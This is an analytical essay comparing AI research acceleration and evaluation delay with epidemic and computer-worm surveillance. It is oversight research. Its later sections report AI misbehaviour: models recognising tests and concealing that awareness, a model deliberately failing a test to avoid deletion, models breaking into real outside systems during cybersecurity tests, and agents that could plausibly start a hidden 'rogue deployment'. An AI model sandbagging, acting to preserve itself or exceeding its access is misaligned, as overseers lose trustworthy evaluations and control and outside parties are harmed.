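A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher works as if they did everything ten times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate.

The result is very sensitive to the importance of compute. Redwood Research's preferred formula is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, but it also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The table gives the labour uplift needed at the start of an acceleration, before ideas get harder:

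| Labour exponent | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

With the same allowance for harder ideas, the middle column runs from about 6 to 67. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was near the top of this range. In April it reported a fourfold uplift and estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that, or a 40-fold uplift. If algorithms provide two-thirds of progress, this implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Few people would believe that Anthropic's researchers now work 40 times as fast, so either labour matters more than Anthropic thought or something besides AI labour has contributed to the doubling.

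A high estimate of the uplift is also weaker evidence of a coming runaway than it may seem. If compute matters more, the same acceleration implies a larger increase in labour, but each further increase in labour also achieves less. In the feedback model, lowering the labour exponent from 0.5 to 0.3 while b stays at 1 reduces f from 0.5 to 0.3, so the steady pace is 1.4 times the old one instead of twice.

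The Cobb-Douglas formula may itself be wrong, because it lets labour replace compute without limit. If the two inputs are instead strong complements, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (Cobb-Douglas assumes 1), even infinite labour could only double the pace of algorithmic progress while compute stayed fixed. A 2.5-fold increase would require more compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity using data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline estimate implies that labour can easily replace compute. A second estimate, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, implies that the two are complements. The data therefore can't yet settle the value of the elasticity, which is the most important parameter in the argument.

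Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute has probably not stayed fixed. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute so that their extra ideas don't have to wait to be tested. Allowing for this reduces the share of the acceleration attributed to AI from METR's 80% to less than half. METR was confident only that training compute was not the cause, so the two claims are compatible. However, Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders would need the company's figures to check it. If the argument is right, further acceleration depends partly on how fast Anthropic can get chips, which is harder to speed up than software development.

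### What the volume of code implies

Kwa, the researcher who wrote METR's July note on code, estimated the uplift from the opposite direction, starting with how much researchers produce. If researchers spent a fraction β of their time coding before AI, and their code output rises by a factor M while their other work stays the same, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of

M^β

If they spend half their time coding and code output rises eightfold, as at Anthropic, the answer is √8, or about 2.8. It barely depends on how easily code can replace other work, because the effect of that assumption cancels out when M is near e², or about 7.4.

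The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up the writing of simple code more than critical code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which implies an uplift of about two. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

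That is a quarter of Cotra's figure. The dates explain some of the gap, since Kwa used data from April to June and Cotra was writing about the autumn, after several more months of acceleration. Kwa also counts only help with coding. A tenfold uplift would be consistent with an eightfold rise in code only if AI made everything else researchers do about 12 times as fast.

Under Redwood Research's formula, a 2.5-fold uplift makes algorithms improve 1.66 times as fast and overall progress 1.44 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that the acceleration was still below twofold. Kwa wrote that a 3.5-fold uplift would double the speed of research, but that figure covers only algorithms. With training compute still growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress takes a 5.3-fold uplift. Kwa's and Cotra's estimates can therefore both be right if the uplift rose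 steeply over the summer. If it did not, some of the acceleration METR measured had another cause.

Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models give them about a 12-fold uplift. The close match with ten is weak evidence, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, however.

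### The case against compounding

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about rapid progress, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The reasons include sharply diminishing returns, the exponentially growing resources that developers need just to keep up the pace, and the difference between benchmarks and real research. Naam still expects very rapid progress.

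In the feedback model, Naam's estimate puts f between 0.1 and 0.2, which would raise the steady pace of algorithmic progress by only 11% to 25%. METR's figures imply a much larger f. If AI alone has raised overall progress to 1.7 times its old pace, algorithms are improving at least twice as fast as before, and sustaining that pace requires an f of 0.5 or more.

Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, and relied partly on the absence of signs of acceleration. That part of the argument is now much weaker, but the part about diminishing returns is largely unaffected, because an f of 0.5 is still only half the value needed for a self-sustaining loop.

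Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes a different objection in a September note. He argues that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because people can hand AI any task they can specify, but the work that remains is essential and hard to specify. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while the collective progress of science has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown if everyone draws ideas from similar models.

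Evidence about open-ended research supports part of this objection. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a major conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and those researchers then graded their work. The agents could build the experimental setup but didn't abandon approaches that were obviously failing. Salvaggio links this unevenness to training on problems with automatically checkable answers.

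In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same unevenness. Current systems can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't yet run a medium-sized internet business. If they have still doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, AI research may be more like mathematics than like business, and weak general judgement may not hold it back much. This reply has force because METR measured the progress of the whole company, including the effect of any human bottlenecks. But METR's index is made of benchmarks, so it could miss slow progress in judgement.

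Linch also expects a doubling to lead to a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up, and sees no strong reason why it would not. An f below one would be such a reason. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) predicted in March that AI coding assistants would bring a year or more of rapid progress without a runaway. Events since then fit that prediction about as well as they fit Linch's.

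Some people on both sides think the dispute matters less than it seems. Linch argues that even a one-off doubling could bring superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on runaway progress. But the difference matters a lot when deciding how quickly changes must be detected. If progress compounds, the tolerable delay keeps getting shorter, whereas after a one-off doubling, a 16-week delay does as much harm next year as it does now.

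### What should we count?

A health agency can count infections, and in that count zero means no disease and 200 is twice as many as 100. AI capability has no agreed zero or unit, so the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale.

Predicted scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index depend only on the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 50 points to every capability and difficulty changes none of them. The size of a point is also a convention. Epoch AI set the scale of a related mathematics index by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

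METR's ratio of 1.9 doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, because changing either multiplies the old and new slopes by the same factor. But the ratio could change if the scale were uneven. If each point near the top represented half as much real ability as a point lower down, the near-doubling would disappear. Test scores alone can't rule this out, because the spacing between points depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve linking ability to scores.

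Task length has a natural zero and unit, but it can still mislead, because nobody has shown whether hours or doublings are the right unit of research ability, and the choice changes how large a gain looks. The estimated jump from Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) to Mythos Preview (87 hours) was six times as large as all previous progress combined if measured in hours, but just under three doublings if every doubling counts equally.

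Effective compute is the closest we have to something we can count, so we can compare its growth directly with an epidemic's. Suppose that training compute triples every year, the rate Kwa gives for compute in general, and that better algorithms used to contribute another factor of three. Effective compute then grew ninefold a year, doubling about every 16 weeks. At twice that pace, it doubles about every eight weeks and grows almost fourfold during a 16-week delay. An epidemic with a three-day doubling time grows that much in six days. By this measure, a week's delay in noticing AI progress matters far less than a week's delay in March 2020, although the AI delays have also been much longer.

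Even this comparison is rough. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data, or from a few changes that help more as models get larger. Four times as many infections will put roughly four times as many people in hospital, but a fourfold increase in effective compute has no fixed effect.

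### Which curve fits the data?

Epoch AI tested whether the data favour a particular growth law. In its April comparison of four capability measures, it fitted eight shapes of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to earlier models and used the result to predict later ones, mainly over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated this. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to all the points, because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly.

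On the three measures that showed an acceleration, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. That pattern is a one-time change in growth rate, not continuous compounding. However, several accelerating curves predicted about as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The names of the curves also depend on the unit. For task length, Epoch AI used the logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and an "exponential" curve means growth faster than exponential.

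Adding companies together can also create an apparent acceleration. Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue has a well-defined unit, and its growth rate was clearly rising. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total accelerated largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. An index that tracks the best model from any company can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

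A single company's record avoids that problem but provides few data points. Suppose that Anthropic's old pace was 15 index points a year. The pace might have jumped to 29 in October 2025 and stayed there, or it might have begun to rise smoothly from 15 that month, doubling about every seven months. Both accounts give a gain of 29 points by October 2026, and the two curves never differ by more than about 4.3 points in between. If individual models scatter around the trend by two or three points, half a dozen of them provide only modest evidence for one curve over the other. Adjusting the date and size of the jump can bring the curves even closer.

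Over the next 16 weeks, models will gain about 9 points if the pace is steady and 19 if it compounds. Over the next year, they will gain 29 points if the pace is steady and 96 if it compounds.

METR has measured an old and a new pace of progress at one developer, Anthropic, and the new pace is faster. Showing that the rate is compounding would require at least a third pace, higher than the second. With one new model every two months, establishing a third pace would probably take another six to eight months, as the second did. Until then, an analyst can put the current growth rate into e^(rd) to estimate the effect of a short delay, but nobody has measured whether r itself is rising.

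## Where else does the comparison with epidemics break down?

Writers on AI were comparing it with COVID-19 before METR measured any acceleration. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, did so on 27 September 2025, when many commentators were calling AI a bubble. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* quotes Schrittwieser as saying that the scale of the pandemic "was obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends" long before politicians and journalists reacted. Schrittwieser argues that people who judge AI by its present mistakes are making the same error as those who reacted late to the pandemic, because AI performance has risen exponentially for years and that growth is unlikely to stop suddenly.

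Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, told readers to think back to February 2020 and placed AI in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* repeats a version of the comparison from the philosopher Will MacAskill: early news reports stressed that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China, which was not reassuring because the number was doubling.

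In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan replied to Shumer that COVID-19 cases followed an S-shaped curve. About a billion people reported infections, and in a world of eight billion that number could not grow tenfold again. Coogan expects AI to change society through a series of such curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust.

Coogan is right about the curve, but the ceiling matters more for a ten-year forecast than for a delay of a few weeks. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the growth rate at size N is r(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. An epidemic that has reached 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original rate, so cases grow almost as much during a week's delay as they would with no ceiling. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* extrapolates over a decade, in which anything that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold. It concedes that continued exponential growth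 is less certain for AI than it was for COVID-19. In 2020 the size of the population set a rough limit on infections, but nobody knows the ceiling for AI.

Progress at Anthropic sped up in the year after Schrittwieser wrote, which fits Schrittwieser's argument. But the harm from a detection delay depends on more than the growth curve, and AI research differs from an epidemic in several of these other factors.

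### Where to look

An outbreak can begin in any town, so a health agency has to spread its tests over millions of people. Frontier AI research takes place at a few well-known firms. Shumer, who runs an AI company, thinks a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the field. An inspector who knows where to look needs far less sampling than the city in the earlier examples, and METR assessed Anthropic with about half a person-year of work. A given delay does the same harm in both cases, but shortening it takes much less work for AI research.

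This advantage doesn't last, because other developers catch up. Some of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The gap is in effect a deadline, because if outsiders take longer than that to learn what a leading firm's model can do, anyone may already be able to download a model that can do the same. METR's report came sixteen weeks, or just under four months, after Anthropic's July cut-off, which barely meets the deadline. The deadline is probably looser for research than for hacking, since someone who downloads a model still needs a great many chips to do frontier research with it.

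### Who holds the evidence

Chinese officials could forbid laboratories to publish the genome of the new coronavirus, but they couldn't keep the virus from reaching other countries, where laboratories could sequence it themselves. An unreleased AI model stays on its developer's computers, so outsiders see only what the developer shows them and publish only what it allows.

The terms of outside review vary between assessments. For its November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different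 terms in future.

A veto can matter even if a developer never uses it. Unlike a redaction, which leaves a visible gap, a vetoed review may leave no trace. Readers who see no critical reviews therefore can't tell whether reviewers found no problems or the developer blocked publication.

The developer also influences when a finding appears. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, mostly from using an early version of the model remotely. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, which came out 47 days later, on 9 November. At Anthropic's recent pace, its models improve as much in 47 days as they once did in about three months. Restricted access therefore makes delay more harmful to governments and the public, who lose time to respond to findings the developer already has.

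One advantage of the developer's control of the evidence is that it can keep nearly complete records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

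A developer can reconstruct the past far better than a health agency can, and it can run a new test on an old model if it has kept a copy. The Seattle Flu Study had 5,270 stored samples from the weeks before its first positive, but nobody could go back and swab the people it had missed. Good records shorten a delay only if someone searches them, however. The evidence of the January incident was in storage for about seven months, and it came to light because an outside organisation needed the files.

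### A subject that can recognise the test

A virus behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing for it, but recent AI models often recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

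As test recognition rose from 72% to 80% between the two models, the share of interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness fell from 11% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have concluded that test awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, when it had risen. Recorded COVID-19 cases could mislead in the same way when infections rose but the share detected fell.

A model that recognizes it is being tested could hide a capability by holding back. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that test awareness undermines the evidence evaluations provide. It expects this awareness to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better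 at concealing it.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an AI judge to examine readings of the model's internal state during behavioural audits. The judge linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, do worse on purpose or point out that the situation looks artificial.

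A model's ability to recognize tests makes delay more harmful when the danger is what the model would do unobserved, because a reassuring result can lengthen the delay without anyone noticing. It is probably a smaller problem for measuring research acceleration, because developers train models hard to score well on coding and mathematics, and a company that uses a model for research every day can see the work it produces. If recent models had been holding back on benchmarks more than older ones, METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration would be too low.

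### A few models instead of many cases

An epidemic produces more data as it grows, but a developer releases only a few models a year, however fast it is progressing. Suppose a company finishes six models in a year, evenly spaced, and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 index points. The 95% range for the slope is then about 7 points a year either side of the estimate. Anthropic's new pace, estimated at 29 points a year, could therefore be anything from 22 to 36. The company would have to produce four times as many models in the same year to halve the error.

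AI capability also rises in steps. A health agency that receives daily counts can watch infections rise, but the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's models went from 12 hours to 87 with a single model, Mythos Preview. A warning threshold of 87 hours would have been reached only once such a model existed. To get a warning one model earlier, Anthropic would have had to set the threshold at 12 hours, about a seventh of the level that concerned it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability as models grow among the limitations of its analysis.

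A single model is much easier to study than a single patient. Every copy is identical, so evaluators can run thousands of tests on the same model and reduce the random error in its score as far as their budget allows. One clear success also shows that every copy has the ability, whereas one positive swab is weak evidence of how many other people have the virus. Evaluators can therefore find out whether any model can yet do something dangerous even when there are few models to test. Having few models makes it much harder to detect a change in the pace of progress, because an observer may have to wait months for the next one, which lengthens the detection delay.

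### What a developer can take back

A developer can stop a training run, withdraw a model from the public or bar its staff from using it, whereas a health agency cannot recall an infection. Even if the developer discovers a dangerous ability late, switching the model off may remove most of the danger, provided the model has never left the company and has done no damage there. In this respect, a delay does less harm than it does in an epidemic.

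A company can't withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded the weights or a thief has stolen them, and it can't make its rivals forget a published method. Switching a model off also leaves in place the research it has already done, including the algorithms it helped design and possibly the next model.

While a model remains contained, the expected harm from delayed detection grows in a way that is closer to linear than to exponential. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance of an irreversible release, such as theft of the model's weights. The chance of a release is about 15% over sixteen weeks and about 27% over thirty-two, so doubling the delay slightly less than doubles the risk. In an epidemic that grows fivefold each week, by contrast, a one-week delay multiplies cases by five and a two-week delay multiplies them by 25. The 1% is only an illustration, and a more capable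 model would do more harm if it escaped.

Containment can also fail during testing. Swabbing a patient's throat doesn't spread the virus, but an AI agent with internet access can do real damage during an evaluation. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, an outside partner had built the tests and told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. The break-ins had happened by the time Anthropic could end the tests and notify the owners of the affected systems.

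### What a delay leads to

In England's first wave, about 1% of infected people died, so an analyst who knew how many infections a delay had added could estimate how many deaths would follow. There is no similar ratio between research capability and harm. The same system might help to design a better battery, a cyberattack or a method for making AI safer, so the harm depends on what people build with it and who uses the result.

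The effects of AI progress are also less evenly spread than those of an epidemic. Coogan points out that anyone could catch COVID-19 at any time, whereas better coding agents will change a software engineer's job long before a surgeon's. Some harms might still reach everyone, such as an attack on a power grid. A sixteen-week delay in noticing faster research could therefore do no harm, or far more harm than the growth in capability would suggest. The average harm might be greater or smaller than from a delay in an epidemic, but the range of outcomes is wider, which favours some investment in earlier warning even if the most likely harm is small.

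### A needless lockdown and a needless pause

Acting on a false alarm also does harm, because a needless lockdown closes schools and businesses and confines millions of people for weeks. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's measures cost £1 trillion or more, and even a small part of that would be a very large amount to spend on an outbreak that was going to die out by itself.

A needless pause at one AI developer would leave expensive chips idle and delay any benefits of its next model, but it wouldn't confine people to their homes as a needless lockdown would. Part of the loss would be easy to bear, because at 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic could stop work for half of every year and still improve its models nearly as fast as it did before October 2025.

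The competitive loss from a pause would be greater. If a developer is four to seven months ahead of the best open-weight models, a three-month pause would use up about two-fifths to three-quarters of that lead, and its closest rivals might overtake it within weeks. A needless pause could do lasting harm if a less careful company took the lead. If all the leading developers paused together, they would avoid this but postpone more of the benefits.

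Epidemics and AI development also differ in who is harmed by mistakes. A needless lockdown harms the same population as a missed outbreak. An AI developer that pauses needlessly mostly harms itself, while a danger it misses would mainly harm other people. If the developer suffers only a tenth of the harm from late detection, it will prefer false alarms to be roughly ten times as rare as the public would.

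This preference has little effect on how soon a detector raises the alarm. In the earlier example of a detector watching Anthropic's index scores, going from one false alarm per hundred models to one per thousand raises the alarm level from 4.6 to 6.9. On average, the running total passes both levels at the third model if the scores scatter by 2 points, and at the fourth if they scatter by 3. The developer's reluctance matters more after the alarm, when the developer has to decide whether to act.

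A brief pause does much less harm than a lockdown, so there is less reason to wait for certainty before pausing. A pause that stops the testing itself is an exception. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, and it suspended its riskiest tests of this kind. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI could resume most evaluation work around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. The pause was justified, but for several weeks Britain's main public evaluator of AI could not run the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

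### Software that copies itself

The comparison is nearly literal for a computer worm, a program that copies itself across a network without anyone opening it. Each infected computer infects others, and growth slows as vulnerable computers run out, so the same equations describe worms and biological viruses. An AI system that copied itself between computers would also spread like an infection, though probably much more slowly than the early worms, because a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs specialised chips, whereas one of the fastest worms was 376 bytes long.

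The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had taken 37 minutes to double. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data that needed no answer, so an infected computer could try about 4,000 addresses a second. After about three minutes the copies produced so much traffic that they slowed one another down, but within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers.

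| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Computers infected | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Growth during a one-minute delay | 1.02-fold | 133-fold |
| Time to grow from 1% of vulnerable computers to all | 4 hours | 56 seconds |

The last two rows assume that doubling continues at the initial rate, so they understate how long the final stage took. Even so, an engineer who noticed each worm when it had reached 1% of its targets had an afternoon to respond to Code Red and about a minute to respond to Slammer.

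*The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2005) proposed detecting such worms early by watching blocks of internet addresses that no computer uses, where any incoming traffic is suspicious. A worm that picks addresses at random hits each block in proportion to the block's size, so a block of 16.8 million addresses, like one that recorded Code Red, receives one attempt in 256. At Slammer's rate, that is about 16 attempts a second from each infected computer, although errors in Slammer's random-number generator kept some copies from ever trying certain blocks.

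Unused addresses also receive plenty of other unwanted traffic, so a detector that reacted to every surge would raise constant false alarms. Zou and colleagues looked instead for steady exponential growth. If I(t) is the number of infected computers at step t, then early in an outbreak

I(t) = (1 + α) × I(t − 1)

where α is the average number of computers that each infected one infects per step. Their system starts estimating α when suspicious traffic surges, and it updates the estimate with each new count. If the estimate settles around a positive constant, a worm is spreading. If the surge has another cause, such as a single hacker, the estimate falls to zero or fluctuates around it. As with case counts, the method also works when the monitors see only a small but constant share of the traffic. Zou and colleagues recommend spreading monitors across many parts of the internet, since some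 worms work through addresses in sequence and could miss a single large block for a long time.

Such a warning could have given people hours to act against Code Red. Even the earliest warning would not have been enough for Slammer, because people could not have responded in time. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is fast for a human response. The blocking relieved congested networks but did not limit the number of infections, because Slammer had already reached almost every vulnerable computer.

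Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. An automatic defence has to tolerate false alarms, which would have been easy with Slammer because few important services used the channel it attacked. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, yet the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. If it had carried a destructive program, the same number of infections would have been far worse.

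Computers with Microsoft's fix installed were immune to Slammer, and would have been at any doubling time. In July 2002, a security researcher found the weakness that the worm would later exploit, and Microsoft released the fix months before the worm appeared.

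## Which surveillance practices can capability assessment use?

An AI developer can prepare before the danger arrives, as Microsoft did with its fix for Slammer, by setting its warning threshold low enough to complete the whole response before models reach the capability level it is worried about. Other practices from epidemic surveillance apply to AI research, and developers, evaluators and lawmakers have begun to adopt some of them.

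### How low should the threshold be?

The gap between the warning threshold and the level of concern should be at least

margin = pace × total lag

The pace is the progress a developer expects per year. The total lag is the time from when a model crosses the threshold to when someone has acted on the warning.

On a logarithmic scale, the growth factor e^(rd) becomes a difference, r × d. AECI is roughly logarithmic, since equal gains in points correspond to equal multiples of task length. The margin on that index is therefore a number of points to subtract.

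The hard part is choosing the pace. Anthropic's own fit to eight models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, gave about 13.6 points a year. METR's chart implies an old trend of about 15 and a new one of about 29. For a lag of sixteen weeks, as long as the public waited after 15 July, the margins are:

| Pace used | Points a year | Margin for 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier trend | 13.6 | 4 |
| 1.9 times that trend | 26 | 8 |
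| METR's chart since October 2025 | 29 | 9 |
| Upper end of METR's range (2.8 times the old trend) | 43 | 13 |

A developer should use the upper estimate, because underestimating does more harm than overestimating. If the true pace is 29 points a year, a 13-point margin gives the warning seven or eight weeks earlier than necessary. A 4-point margin covers only seven or eight of the sixteen weeks, so the response arrives about two months after models have passed the level of concern.

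According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on its index corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that held for AECI, a 9-point margin would correspond to a factor of about 3.5 in task length. A developer worried about models that can do a month (160 hours) of skilled work would then set its threshold at about 46 hours. The conversion is rough, because AECI relies mostly on internal benchmarks and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

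One unusually good model can use up most of the margin. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, which would have risen by about two points in the two months since Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a pace rather than a level, so its margin depends on how fast the pace is rising. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the baseline as the fastest rate that lasted at least three model generations. If the pace doubles every seven months, it rises by a factor of 1.44 in sixteen weeks. A warning sixteen weeks before the pace reaches twice the baseline would therefore have to come at 1.4 times the baseline.

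But establishing a new slope from index scores takes another six to eight months. With those months added to the lag, the warning would have to come below the baseline, before any acceleration has begun. If progress compounds that fast, a developer can't rely on measuring the slope and needs signals that change sooner. Anthropic's threshold also applies when the company only expects a doubling, which helps if someone writes the forecast down. Anthropic also suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for lighter precautions.

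### Timing each stage

To calculate a margin, a developer has to know its total lag. The 7-1-7 target sets a separate limit for each stage of an outbreak response, and AI assessments could have similar limits. Published dates already give the length of the later stages, including for a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

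| Assessment | Last date covered | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | 16 March | 19 May | 64 |
| Anthropic's August risk report | 15 July | 14 August | 30 |
| METR's review of that report | 15 July | 5 November | 113 |
| METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 | 23 September | 9 November | 47 |

The table leaves out the earliest stages, from a trained model to its first test and from that test to an internal report. The day most employees get access to a model would be a good starting point for measuring delay. METR used that date to place unreleased models on its timeline, and Brinsa calls it one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Publishing the date could show rivals how far ahead a developer is, but the developer could instead publish only the number of days each stage took.

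A developer should also measure how long it takes to notice its own mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Writing a risk report a week faster helps little if a fault can go unnoticed for most of a year.

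Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and has AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. Such logs would also record when each stage began and ended. However, Anthropic's policy treats such goals as public aims it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

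### Testing models before their release

If scores rise 29 points a year, a developer that tests a model only at release, after three months of internal use, needs about 7 more points of margin. Models in internal use can include a company's strongest. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August risk report described an unreleased Anthropic model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

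METR has moved towards testing earlier. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned periodic assessments of each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. It carried out this plan in the four-company pilot, with access to each company's most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A test on release day would come too late for this kind of risk, because the agents are already at work inside the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic company-wide assessment much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release.

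METR had less direct access in its later assessment of Anthropic. According to Brinsa, it worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. The records and interviews were enough to estimate a trend from Anthropic's scores, but METR had to rely on tests that Anthropic had chosen and run.

Tests during training may underestimate a model's capability, because an unfinished model may do worse than the final version. A developer can partly correct for this by forecasting the final scores. Anthropic already makes such forecasts, and Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes forecasts of a future model's metrics. A developer that records its forecasts and later compares them with the results will learn how much to trust them. A reliable forecast could trigger the response before the model exists, which is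 the only way to make the detection lag negative.

### How often to assess

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. At the pace METR measured, its models gain about 7 points in three months and 14 or 15 in six. At the old pace, six months brought only 7 or 8. A developer that wants to limit the progress between assessments can set

interval = permitted progress / pace

Anthropic would now have to report about every three months to allow no more progress between reports than a six-month interval used to. That is still within its range, but if the pace of progress doubled again, it would have to report every six or seven weeks.

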